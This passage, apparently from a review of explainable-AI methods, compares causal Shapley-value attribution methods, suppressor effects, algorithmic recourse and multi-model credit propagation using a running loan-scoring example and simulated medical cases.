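Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, propose DAG-SHAP, which avoids the double counting. It fixes one arrow's value without changing the feature's other arrows. An arrow into a feature must come before the arrows that leave it. A feature's credit is the sum of the credits of its outgoing arrows. In the loan case, the arrow from the years to the ratio gets 2.5 and the arrow from the ratio to the score gets the remaining 2.5, so the features' credits add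 up to 5.

The asymmetric method gives the same scores as DAG-SHAP here, but the two methods can differ when inputs interact. The asymmetric method adds a cause only before its effects, so the cause gets no credit for their interaction. DAG-SHAP can add a cause's direct arrow to the output after the arrow from its effect. This makes DAG-SHAP less sensitive to an arrow of zero strength, but such an arrow still changes its scores for the XOR program from 1/4 each to 1/6 for the first input and 1/3 for the second.

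Sun and colleagues also object to symmetric causal attribution. Setting the ratio on its own credits it with the part that came from the years. They illustrate this with an example in which the first input is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the second is the first plus another number drawn the same way, and the output is the larger of the two inputs. For inputs of 1 and 2, they report DAG-SHAP scores of 3/2 and 1/2, and say the first input should get more.

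That example mixes two references. It starts from an output of 0, but once it switches the first input, it uses the average random number instead of 0. If the calculation starts from the average output, which is 1, DAG-SHAP gives each input ½, while symmetric causal attribution gives the first ¼ and the second ¾. The methods still disagree, but the first input no longer gets the larger share.

The experiments also don't show that the definition of DAG-SHAP is better than its rivals, only that the software computes what the definition requires. On simulated data with a neural network, DAG-SHAP had an average error of 6.84, compared with 19.80 for interventional attribution, 58.75 for symmetric causal attribution and 78.92 for the asymmetric version. It also had the smallest errors on census and wage data. But the team obtained the "correct" scores by splitting each feature into copies with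 one outgoing arrow each and then applying the asymmetric method, which on a graph split this way is the same calculation as DAG-SHAP.

### Explaining the outcome instead of the score

All the methods so far explain the program's output. Do-Shapley values, which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022, explain the real outcome. As Sun and colleagues describe the difference, causal attribution averages the prediction f(X) after an intervention, while do-Shapley averages the outcome Y:

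$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

For the lender, Y would be whether the person repays. The lender can't assign people to jobs and wait to see who defaults, so it has to work out the effects of interventions from ordinary records. This is possible only if those effects are identifiable, meaning that the causal graph and the records together determine them. Heskes and colleagues warn that even a complete graph and unlimited records don't guarantee identifiability.

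The simplest sufficient conditions are that the graph has no loops and that the records include every common cause of the variables in it. The distribution of the remaining variables after an intervention is then

$$P(X_{\text{rest}} \mid do(X_S = x_S)) = \prod_{j \notin S} P(X_j \mid \text{direct causes of } X_j)$$

with the variables in S fixed at their new values. In practice, we leave out the equations for the variables we have set and keep the rest. The records also need to contain people with the required combinations of values, or there is nothing from which to estimate some of these probabilities.

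A do-Shapley value needs such an average for every group of features, so a single hidden common cause can prevent the calculation. Poor health, for example, can shorten someone's time in a job and also lead to missed payments. If the lender doesn't record health, people with short job histories will default more often even if changing their job history would make no difference. Causal attribution is easier for the score than for default because the program computes the score from the features alone, so the only hidden causes that matter are those shared by two or more features.

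### Where the graph comes from

The most direct source of knowledge about causes among the inputs is someone who knows the subject. But datasets often have hundreds of features, and Frye and colleagues point out that it is extremely rare to know the full causal model behind the data.

Heskes and colleagues therefore ask the analyst only to sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and say whether the correlations inside each group of two or more come from hidden common causes or from the features affecting each other. In the bike example, the groups were the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather. The software draws values for the missing features group by group. Setting one feature in a group changes the others if the features affect each other, but not if a hidden common cause links them. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package for R and Python that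 accepts this input.

Two earlier methods, interventional and conditional attribution, are special cases of causal attribution. Causal attribution becomes interventional if the analyst puts all the features in one group and assumes that hidden common causes explain every correlation between them. It becomes conditional if the analyst instead assumes that all the features in the group affect each other. Someone who reads either kind of score as a claim about the world is therefore making the corresponding assumption, probably without knowing it.

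Causal discovery tries to learn the graph from data. A well-known procedure, the PC algorithm, starts by connecting every pair of variables. It removes a connection if the two variables are independent after controlling for some of the others. It then uses the pattern of remaining connections to work out the direction of some arrows, but often not all. With only the years and the ratio, it would find a connection but couldn't determine its direction. It also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so it would exclude one of the lender's main possibilities without testing it.

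Sani and colleagues use FCI, a related procedure that allows for hidden common causes. They put the model's predictions into the graph together with features people can understand, such as the shape of a bird's wing, even if the model works from pixels. The only rule they impose in advance is that a prediction can't cause a feature. The resulting graph separates features that cause the prediction from those that only share a hidden cause with it, and marks the undecided cases.

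The simulation used 5,000 images of bars, circles and rectangles. The simulated behaviour depended only on vertical bars and circles, but circles also made rectangles more likely to appear. The researchers trained a network to predict the behaviour, then left circles off the list of features. The FCI algorithm correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's output. It also found that rectangles and the output were linked only by a hidden common cause, which pointed to the missing circles.

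The tests on real images had no known answer to check the results against. For a network that sorts birds into nine groups, the team ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data, and wing shape and wing pattern were the most stable causes. For a network that detects pneumonia, they used 239 chest X-rays and found three stable causes, all conditions that doctors associate with pneumonia. The researchers consider the results sensible but acknowledge that they have no expertise in birds or lungs. Their method describes how a model behaves in general, so it couldn't explain why one applicant was refused.

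*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines causal discovery with scores for single predictions. The method learns a causal graph with the PC algorithm and estimates the strength of each arrow with IDA. It then calculates causal Shapley values, multiplies each one by the feature's share of the total causal effect on the real outcome, and rescales the results to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. A feature with no causal path to the outcome gets a score of zero.

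In one of the simulated datasets in the Causal SHAP paper, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer. Both also make people drink more coffee, which has no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of 0, while KernelSHAP gave it 1.95, which the paper treats as a mistake. It would be a mistake if the score described the causes of cancer, but a model trained on this data may well use coffee to make its predictions, and then coffee does affect the output. A lender whose model relied on a feature that merely correlates with default could use Causal SHAP and report that the feature played no part in refusing a loan.

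Another drawback of the multiplication is that the scores depend on the units of measurement. Suppose job tenure affects the ratio and the ratio affects repayment. If the lender measures tenure in years, the loan scores are 1.25 and 3.75. If it measures tenure in months, the effect of one unit is twelve times smaller, and the scores become about 0.14 and 4.86. The lender would have to put all its features on a common scale first, and the choice of scale would then influence the explanation.

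The evidence for Causal SHAP is mixed. In the coffee example, its scores for smoking and stress were the closest to the paper's reference scores. The researchers had calculated the reference scores with ordinary SHAP after removing coffee from the data, so a method that ignores coffee had an advantage. On two medical datasets, they added features to a model from most to least important and measured how well it predicted. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 on the first dataset, where 1 is perfect, and the next best method scored 0.8589. On the second, the scores were 0.6271 and 0.6263. These leads are far smaller than the variation between runs, and a feature can do well on this test by predicting the outcome without causing it.

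### When an arrow is wrong

The experiments with Causal SHAP and DAG-SHAP don't include a deliberately wrong graph, so they don't show how quickly the scores deteriorate as errors accumulate. But in the loan case, even one wrong arrow can change the scores. Suppose a common cause affects both the years and the ratio, but the lender draws an arrow from the years to the ratio. The years should get 0, but they get 1.25 under the symmetric method and 2.5 under the asymmetric one, and the ratio loses the same amount. If the lender instead leaves out a real arrow, the years get 0 and their influence disappears from the explanation.

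An auditor can't detect either mistake by checking the total or rerunning the program, because the scores add up to 5 points and each applicant's output is the same whichever graph is used.

A lender that is unsure which causal graph is right can calculate the scores under each graph it considers plausible. Here it would report that the years in the job account for between 0 and 2.5 of the 5 points, depending on whether and how they affect the ratio. That range is useful to a regulator who wants to know whether the formula indirectly penalises people who have recently changed jobs. It doesn't belong in the applicant's refusal letter, because the years had no effect on this applicant's score.

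## Judging what the explanation says about the world outside the model

A high payment ratio can raise an applicant's risk score in an accurate model even if high ratios don't make people default. An applicant who is correctly told that the ratio raised the score may therefore draw a false conclusion about what causes default.

### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how this happens with a simulated medical test. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The simulation computes the glucose reading as

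$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

C is the grams of carbohydrate in the breakfast, and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not. U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, whatever they ate.

Suppose the reading is 140. After 60 g of carbohydrate, the expected reading is 109 without diabetes and 149 with it. The reading is 3.1 standard deviations from the first value and 0.9 from the second, so it is about 81 times as likely with diabetes as without. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.15 to 0.85 by 81 gives a probability of about 93%. After 120 g, the expected readings are 133 and 173. A reading of 140 is then close to the value expected without diabetes, and the probability of diabetes is about 0.1%.

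An accurate model will therefore lower its estimate when the carbohydrate figure rises. A feature attribution will correctly show that breakfast lowered the prediction, even though breakfast has no effect on diabetes in this simulation.

Glucose is a collider, meaning a variable with arrows coming in from two others, in this case breakfast and diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are independent in the population as a whole, but they become associated once we know the glucose reading, because if a large breakfast explains a high reading, diabetes is less likely. Breakfast is a suppressor. It carries no information about diabetes by itself, but it improves the prediction by letting the model subtract the part of the reading that came from food. Statisticians disagree about the exact definition of a suppressor, and Martin and Haufe use a broader one that covers any feature connected to the outcome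 by a path containing a collider.

For a patient who ate 120 g and has a reading of 140, the probability of diabetes depends on what we know:

| What we know | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 15% |
| Breakfast only | 15% |
| Glucose only | 61.4% |
| Both | 0.1% |

If the model outputs these true probabilities, conditional attribution gives breakfast ½(15 − 15) + ½(0.1 − 61.4), or about −30.7 percentage points, and glucose about +15.8. The two scores add up to the fall from 15% to 0.1%.

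### Intervening on the context

The name cc-Shapley stands for "causal context Shapley". The method scores one feature at a time and treats the others as its context. Ordinary Shapley values of this kind observe both the feature and its context, while cc-Shapley observes the feature but sets the context from outside. For a feature X and a group S of other features, it uses the difference

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

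and averages this over all groups with the usual Shapley weights.

When we score breakfast, the context is glucose. If a patient's body produced a reading of 140, something must have caused it, so learning about the breakfast changes the probability of diabetes. If someone had instead set the patient's glucose to 140 from outside, the value would not be evidence about the breakfast or the diabetes. Learning what the patient ate would then leave the probability of diabetes at 15%, so breakfast gets a score of zero.

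When we score glucose, the context is breakfast. Nothing in the graph causes breakfast, so setting breakfast and observing it give the same result, and the score for glucose stays at +15.8.

| Method | Breakfast | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional attribution | −30.7 | +15.8 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | +15.8 |

The do-Shapley scores are both zero because that method also intervenes on the feature it is scoring, and changing someone's glucose doesn't give them diabetes or cure it. These zeros correctly describe the causes, but they don't help a doctor who wants to know which measurements indicate the disease. Heskes and colleagues' method, which causally attributes the model's output, still gives breakfast a negative score because the output depends on breakfast.

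A feature can therefore have a positive cc-Shapley score without causing the outcome. The score of +15.8 means that a high glucose reading is a sign of diabetes. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that the scores also lose a useful property, since they no longer have to add up to the change in the prediction. Our patient's probability of diabetes fell from 15% to 0.1%, yet the only nonzero score is positive, so the scores don't explain why the model gave this patient such a low probability.

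To compute the breakfast score, the analyst only needs to know that glucose causes neither breakfast nor diabetes. In general, the analyst needs a causal graph of the features and the outcome, and has to assume that no hidden factor affects two of them. The analyst then estimates an equation that predicts each variable from its direct causes, and uses these equations to simulate a population in which the context is set from outside. Two models are trained on the simulated data, one with the feature and one without. Each possible context needs its own pair of models, so the current method suits only small problems.

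Martin and Haufe first tested the idea on 3,000 randomly generated linear systems with eight features each. They measured how one feature's apparent importance changed when they added a second feature as context. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the first feature's importance a great deal, while intervening on it left that importance unchanged. They used an algorithm to infer the causal graphs from the data, which they had generated with the linear relationships and kind of noise that the algorithm needs. Real data may not meet these conditions.

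In the second simulation, the inputs are body mass index, glucose and average blood sugar, and a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, but cc-Shapley values had the correct sign.

They also used real measurements of eight proteins, with a causal graph from earlier research, to predict the level of one protein from the others. Ordinary Shapley values gave the protein PKC a mixed or negative role, although PKC, considered alone, had a slightly positive association with the target. The cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive, which may well be an improvement, but nobody knows the correct scores for these proteins.

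A simpler way to avoid the collider problem is to examine each feature alone, but that misses features that matter only in combination. For example, neither input of the XOR program predicts the output by itself. Martin and Haufe's example of this, the product of two inputs that are each 0 or 1, doesn't work because the product must be 0 if either input is 0, so each input is informative alone.

### What would make an attribution correct

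Haufe and colleagues use suppressors to argue that feature attribution has no agreed definition of correctness. Researchers usually invent an algorithm, then show that its results look sensible on a few datasets. In LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around a single prediction, the algorithm serves as the definition of importance, so there is no independent definition to check its results against.

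Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum standard called the statistical association property. If a method gives a feature a score significantly different from zero, the feature must be statistically associated with the outcome. Breakfast is independent of diabetes, so any method that gives it such a score fails. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derived the scores of many methods for a small problem with two correlated features, and found that several couldn't give the suppressor a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues list Shapley values, LIME, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations among the methods that fail, though the result for Shapley values can depend on how the method treats absent inputs.

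Simple models have the same problem. In one example, the first input equals the target minus the second input, and the second input is independent of the target. The best linear model adds the two inputs, which recovers the target exactly. Both inputs have a weight of 1, but the output is statistically independent of the second. A regulator who saw such a weight on a protected characteristic might accuse the developer of discrimination, even though the model was using the characteristic to remove its influence from another input.

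The usual tests don't catch explanations that highlight a suppressor. One common test deletes the features an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model gets worse. Deleting a suppressor makes the model worse, so the explanation passes.

However, the model does use the suppressor. Changing breakfast from 60 g to 120 g lowers the model's output from 93% to 0.1%, so a method that gave breakfast a score of zero would be wrong about the model. Haufe and colleagues accept that removing a suppressor lowers accuracy, and that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses. Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, agrees that these methods are for examining the model and shouldn't be used as a source of facts about the world.

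This reply is right about the program, and it shows that Haufe and colleagues claim too much when they consider the association property necessary for every purpose they discuss, including finding faults in models. Suppose a nurse types 120 g instead of 60 g and the clinic sends a diabetic patient home. The explanation that would reveal the mistake, that breakfast lowered the prediction, is the one their standard forbids. The loan applicant with the wrong income is in a similar position.

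The argument is stronger for scientific discovery and choosing treatments, where people do use the scores to learn about the outcome. For those uses, a score with no stated meaning is dangerous, and knowing that the model uses a feature isn't enough. It's less clear how often suppressors cause trouble in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier paper on the same problem, says this is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields.

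Vowels describes the opposite mistake, where a feature that matters in the world gets a score near zero. If tenure affects default only by changing the payment ratio, a model that already has the ratio gains nothing from tenure and may ignore it. A researcher looking for the causes of default would then wrongly rule out tenure. Vowels showed this in a simulation with nine variables, using linear models, random forests and neural networks, so a more flexible model doesn't solve the problem. For a first look at the data, Vowels recommends measuring each feature's association with the outcome separately, or using causal discovery.

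The gap also appears in real data. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, studied 9,915 Americans, some of whom were eligible for an employer's retirement savings plan. Having an individual retirement account was the second most important feature for predicting a person's financial assets, but only the seventh most important for predicting how much eligibility would change those assets. Both rankings describe fitted models, and the second also depends on how well the researchers estimated the effect of eligibility, so neither is a list of established causes.

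### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known warning of this kind. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another model learned readable rules from the same data, and one of those rules was that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

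Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. This had worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule was true of the records, but a hospital that used it to send asthmatic patients home would have removed the care that had kept their death rate low. The researchers couldn't tell whether the neural network had learned the same rule or something worse, so they chose a less accurate logistic regression instead.

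Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model that people could still read, with a separate graph showing the effect of each feature and of some pairs of features. It also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but this time a doctor could see the pattern and correct it. Deleting the asthma column might not have worked, since other features, such as a record of asthma medicine, could reveal the same information.

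The association property wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because asthma really was associated with survival. Even a causal analysis could go wrong, because under the care hospitals gave at the time, asthma may well have caused patients to survive more often by getting them into intensive care. The hospitals needed to know what would happen to each patient at home, which is a question about a different intervention. Someone has to specify that intervention before using any method to answer the question.

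### When a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect

The graphs in that model resemble a common tool called the partial dependence plot. To draw one for the payment ratio, we set everyone's ratio to the same value, leave their other features alone, run the model and average the outputs. We then repeat this for other values and join the averages into a curve:

$$PD(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(x,\, z_i\bigr)$$

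where x is the chosen value and zᵢ stands for person i's other features. This is the same average that interventional attribution uses when only one input keeps the value of the case.

The curve always describes the model. Zhao and Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that it has the same form as a formula of Judea Pearl's for computing causal effects from ordinary records:

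$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x)] = \sum_{z} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x, Z = z]\,P(Z = z)$$

The plot therefore equals the causal effect of X on the average outcome under these conditions:

- The model's output is close to the true average outcome for people with the given features.
- None of the other features is an effect of X.
- The other features block every "back-door path", which is a path between X and the outcome that starts with an arrow into X. Usually, this means that they account for the common causes of X and the outcome.

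As with do-Shapley values, the records must also cover the required combinations of features. The first condition and this last one concern how well the model fits the data. The other two depend on a causal graph, which is needed however accurate the model is.

In the loan case, the plot for years in the job is a flat line because the formula gives the years no weight. If more years in a job lower the payment ratio, the second condition fails, and the flat line leaves out the influence the years have through the ratio. The plot for the ratio is the rising line 5 + 0.5R. It could show the ratio's true effect on default if the score were an accurate estimate of default risk and the years were the only common cause of the ratio and default. An unrecorded illness that affects both the ratio and default would violate the third condition.

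The plots in the breakfast example also fail. The breakfast plot slopes down because the other features include glucose, which breakfast affects. The glucose plot slopes up because diabetes causes high glucose, and no other feature can block the direct arrow from diabetes, the outcome, to glucose.

### Actions that change the decision, and actions that change the outcome

Mistakes about the world harm people most in recourse, when they try to change a decision made about them. People treat a counterfactual explanation as advice, but it usually holds the other inputs fixed, and a real action can change those too.

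Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example of a bank that accepts applicants if their salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If only the salary changed, it would have to rise to $100,000. But if 30% of any raise ends up in the bank, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because the balance then rises to $28,000 and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. An explanation that ignores this causal link would therefore overstate the raise needed as $25,000 instead of $10,000.

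Side effects can also make an action fail. An applicant who changes jobs to earn more starts with zero years in the new job, which would count against them in a model that gave weight to tenure. A lender therefore needs a causal graph of the features to recommend actions, and needs the equations as well to promise a particular person a result. As Haufe and colleagues note, Karimi and his co-authors later showed that a general guarantee requires perfect knowledge of these equations, which ordinary records can't supply, and they developed methods that work with partial knowledge.

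Knowing how the features affect each other isn't enough if the aim is to change the actual outcome. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, changing the model's decision, from improvement, changing the outcome the model is meant to predict. In its example, a hospital uses symptoms to screen visitors for Covid. An infected visitor could get in by taking cough drops, but would still be infected.

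Some applicants could game the loan program even more easily. The lender could truthfully tell some people with low incomes and small debts, "We would have accepted you if you had left the income field blank." This is terrible advice, and a tool that searched for the smallest change to the form could easily produce it.

König and colleagues had earlier proposed recommending only actions that improve both the prediction and the outcome, in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021). In the later paper they drop the requirement about the prediction, because it could rule out cheaper ways to improve just because the model doesn't recognise them. Their method looks for the least costly action a for which

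$$P(Y_{\text{after}} = 1 \mid do(a),\, x_{\text{before}}) \ge \gamma$$

Here Y = 1 is the good outcome, x describes the person before acting, and γ is the level of confidence the person wants. A lender that has only the causal graph, and not the equations, can estimate this probability for a group of similar people, provided there are no hidden common causes.

The method recommends acting only on causes of the outcome. Such actions leave the relationship between features and outcome intact, so a good model remains accurate afterwards. Taking cough drops breaks that relationship, because not having a cough is then weaker evidence that someone isn't infected. König and colleagues can therefore derive a minimum acceptance rate from the probability of improvement. If the group's probability of improvement is 95% and an ideal model accepts people with a predicted probability above 50%, the model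 will accept at least 90% of the group.

The researchers compared the approaches on four simulated datasets, two of them based on realistic situations. In one, a model predicts programming skill from causes such as a degree and from signs such as activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. With counterfactual explanations and the earlier causal recourse, everyone was advised to improve their GitHub profile. With the new method, they were advised to get a degree or more experience. In the three datasets where people could improve their prediction without improving the real outcome, the two older approaches almost never improved that outcome. Their recommendations also often failed when the researchers retrained the model on the same data, while those of the new method nearly always kept working.

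The recommended actions require more effort from people, since earning a degree takes longer than adding to a profile. The tests also gave every method the correct causal knowledge, which the researchers admit is rarely available. The results therefore show what is possible with a good causal graph, and a lender with a doubtful graph should expect worse results.

Bad recourse can also damage the model. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when many applicants follow a lender's advice and the lender then retrains its model. If people open unneeded credit cards to raise their scores, card ownership stops predicting repayment, the new model gives it less weight, and the old advice no longer works. The paper looks for a stable model, one that would be reproduced by retraining on data from applicants who had responded to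 it.

In the experiments, the advantage of a stable model over one that ignored people's reactions grew as the reactions became stronger. On the simulated loan data, however, repeated full retraining never converged when reactions were strong. The other dataset describes 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, but its "true" scores came from a logistic regression on the same features instead of from later repayments. Those scores can't show whether following the advice would have made anyone a better borrower.

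Supplying the true income of 4.0 would get our applicant accepted without improving their ability to repay, so it would fail König and colleagues' test for good recourse. But König and colleagues also distinguish recourse from contesting a decision, and say that an explanation used to contest a decision has to reflect the model's actual reasons. The applicant's ratio was 30 all along, so the applicant doesn't need to become a better borrower, and the lender has to explain what its program did with the blank field.

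An applicant who really earns 3.0 thousand would need the other kind of advice. Cutting debt payments from 1.2 to 1.02 thousand would lower the ratio to 34. The lender can promise acceptance based on the formula alone, as long as it doesn't change the model, but it needs evidence about borrowers before claiming that the cut would also make default less likely.

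## Following a constructed feature back to the raw data

The payment ratio accounts for all 5 points between our applicant's score and the reference applicant's, but the application form doesn't ask for a payment ratio. The software computed it from debt payments and income. To trace the 5 points back to the form, we can combine the division and the score formula into one:

score = 5 + 50 × payments / income

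We then calculate Shapley values for payments and income. The reference applicant pays 0.9 thousand and earns 3.0 thousand, which gives a score of 20. Changing the payments to our applicant's 1.2 thousand raises the score to 25. Changing the income has no effect, because the fill-in rule set our applicant's income to 3.0 thousand as well. The Shapley value is therefore +5 for payments and 0 for income.

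The arithmetic is correct, but it hides the step that caused the refusal.

With the true income of 4.0, the result is very different. Switching only the payments still gives a score of 25. Switching only the income gives 16.25, and switching both gives 20. The Shapley values are therefore

$$\text{payments: } \tfrac{1}{2}(25 - 20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(20 - 16.25) = +4.375$$

$$\text{income: } \tfrac{1}{2}(16.25 - 20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(20 - 25) = -4.375$$

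Our applicant has larger debts than the reference applicant, but also a larger income that makes up for them. The fill-in rule removed the larger income from the data.

We can also change the reference to the foil in the applicant's own question, the same applicant with the true income on file.

| Case (payments, income) | Reference (payments, income) | Difference in score | Payments | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
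| 1.2 and 3.0, as recorded | 0.9 and 3.0, the reference applicant | 5 | +5 | 0 |
| 1.2 and 4.0, the true values | 0.9 and 3.0, the reference applicant | 0 | +4.375 | −4.375 |
| 1.2 and 3.0, as recorded | 1.2 and 4.0, the true values | 5 | 0 | +5 |

In the first and last rows, the payment ratio rises from 30 to 40 and gets +5, so the features rank the same in both, although the raw data behind them have swapped places.

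We can trace the last row back one more step, to the fill-in rule's two inputs, the income field and the training median. The median is 3.0 in both cases, but the field is blank in one and contains 4.0 in the other, so all 5 points go to the blank field. The same step would give the blank no credit in a comparison with the reference applicant, who stated an income of 3.0, because the program used 3.0 for both applicants.

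### Passing credit back through several models

Combining two formulas by hand is easy, but many pipelines feed the outputs of whole models into other models. A bank's model might use a credit score from one company and a fraud score from another. An attribution for the bank's model would then show that the credit score mattered, but the applicant would learn very little from that.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, developed a method for this called G-DeepSHAP. It starts with the last model, divides the credit among that model's inputs, and then passes each input's credit back to the model that produced it. Let h₁ to hₖ be the stages in order, and let fᵢ be the first i stages combined. For a case xᵉ and a reference xᵇ, the rule is

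$$\psi^{k} = \hat{\phi}(h_k, x^e, x^b)$$

$$\psi^{i} = \hat{\phi}(h_i, x^e, x^b)\,\bigl(\psi^{i+1} \oslash (f_i(x^e) - f_i(x^b))\bigr), \quad i = k-1, \dots, 1$$

Here, φ̂ is the attribution for one stage on its own, and ψⁱ is the credit that the inputs of stage i receive for the final output. The symbol ⊘ means entry-by-entry division, with the result set to 0 wherever the divisor is 0. The division rescales a stage's own attribution from the units of its output to points of the score.

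In the loan case, the ratio gets 5 points at the last stage. At the division stage, the payments account for the ratio's whole rise of 10, from 30 to 40, so they get 10 × 5/10 = 5 points, the same as before. To compare a case with a population, the analyst repeats this calculation for each reference person and averages the results.

In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) prove that the credits add up to the full difference in the output at every stage, and that the rule gives exact Shapley values if every stage is linear. Otherwise the rule is an approximation, and it can fail in the loan case. With the true income of 4.0, our applicant's ratio is 30, the same as the reference applicant's. The divisor is therefore 0, so no credit passes back, and payments and income both get 0 instead of +4.375 and −4.375. If the income were 3.99, just 10 a month lower, the rule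 would give about +4.38 and −4.34. Checking the total wouldn't reveal the problem, because +4.375 and −4.375 also add up to 0. In this case, the analyst could avoid it by multiplying by the score formula's slope, 0.5, instead of dividing.

The method's main advantage is that each company can keep its model private. The bank explains its own model and tells the credit and fraud companies how much their scores contributed to its output. Each company divides that contribution among its own inputs and sends the result back. They must all cooperate and use the same reference people. The bank must also send a separate contribution for each reference person, because the rescaling differs between them.

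Chen and colleagues tried this on real applications for home equity loans. They divided the 22 features among three imaginary institutions, trained a model for each, and explained the predictions for 1,000 applicants, using 100 people as a reference. The bank's own explanation ranked the fraud and credit scores as extremely important. Tracing that importance back to the raw features showed that the fraud score relied heavily on how long ago the applicant had opened their oldest account, and the credit score on how recently they had missed a payment.

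The team checked the explanations with ablation tests, which replace the features given the most credit with their average values and measure how much the prediction changes. G-DeepSHAP did about as well as the best alternatives, the sampling methods KernelSHAP and IME, and was several orders of magnitude faster. It did much better than LIME and was about ten times faster. In a second pipeline, a neural network extracted features from handwritten digits and a tree model used them to recognise zeros. Here, G-DeepSHAP was about ten times faster than the alternatives. When the team removed the top 10% of pixels, it beat KernelSHAP and LIME and roughly matched IME.

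These results support using the method where speed matters, but they don't show that the credits are close to exact Shapley values, because an ablation test only checks whether the top-ranked features affect the output. No real companies took part, and the "fraud" model was trained to predict repayment. Chen and colleagues suggest their method for finding faults and generating scientific ideas. For high-stakes decisions, they say it may be better to run an exact method to completion or use a model simple enough to read, although neither may be possible when the models belong to different companies. Our lender owns its whole pipeline and has only two raw numbers to switch, so it can get the exact answer from four runs.

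### Weights recorded in pounds

Passing credit backwards can also help engineers find a data error that affects many people. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths using American health surveys from 1999 to 2008, and tested it on surveys from 2009 to 2014. They deliberately converted people's weights in the 2011–2014 data from kilograms to pounds, more than doubling the recorded numbers, but did not adjust the model for the change.

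The model's accuracy hardly changed, falling from 0.868 to 0.860 on a common measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Ordinary attributions for weight weren't much help in finding the error either. Their distribution was skewed in the altered years but had the same general shape as in the training data. The team thought that someone who hadn't coloured the points by survey year might have missed the error.

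They then explained the model's error instead of its prediction, by adding the error calculation as a final stage in the series. This exposed the problem among people who had died. Higher weight lowered the model's predicted risk of death, so the inflated weights made it wrongly predict survival, and the method attributed many of the resulting errors to weight. Among people who had survived, the problem stayed hidden because the inflated weights made correct predictions more confident.

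A lender could look for faulty income data in the same way, but only among people it had accepted, because it can't calculate the error without knowing whether they repaid. Our applicant never received a loan, so the lender can't check their data this way.

### Splitting a category into columns

One-hot encoding splits a category such as employment type into columns of 0s and 1s, and an attribution method then scores each column separately. As a result, the same fact can take up two places in the ranking of features. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose predicted risk of lung cancer is low both because "smoker = no" is 1 and because "smoker = yes" is 0.

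The usual remedy is to add up the scores of all the columns that came from one category. Chen and colleagues do the same for groups of features in general, such as the genes in one biological pathway. If a gene belongs to several pathways, simple addition counts it more than once, so they scale the totals down.

Adding up the columns makes the explanation easier to read but doesn't always undo the effect of splitting the category. Suppose a program flags applications from self-employed people who want a large loan, and we compare such an applicant with a salaried person who wants a small loan. If employment type is a single input, the program flags the application only when both inputs change, so employment type and loan size get ½ each.

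Now suppose employment is stored in two columns, and the program checks that "self-employed" is 1 and "salaried" is 0. It still makes the same decision about every real applicant. But three inputs now all have to change, so each gets ⅓ of the credit. The two employment columns together get ⅔, and loan size falls from ½ to ⅓ only because the software stored employment differently.

The extra credit comes from imaginary people who are both self-employed and salaried, or neither. Switching all of a category's columns together avoids creating such people and restores the credit of ½ each. For a model that only adds up weighted columns, summing the columns' credits gives the same result.

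### Grouping ages and merging races

Hwang and colleagues tested two other routine choices, grouping ages into ranges and merging racial categories. They used 2018 survey data from Virginia and models made up of many decision trees. One task was to predict whether each of 46,144 people earned more than $50,000, and the other was to predict whether each of 25,524 people had public health insurance.

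In one set of experiments, the researchers changed the features before training and trained a separate model on each version of the data. Age became less important when they divided it into fewer ranges. For some people, it moved by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking, and it often fell by 3 to 5 places where it had been the most important feature. Separating one racial group from all the others also lowered the average importance of race, whichever group they chose.

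The income task has only 8 features, so for a shift of 20 places to be possible, the ranking must have counted the columns of each category separately instead of summing them first. Part of the shift was correct, because a model given only whether someone is over 50 can't use age as precisely as one given the exact age, and retraining can change a ranking by itself.

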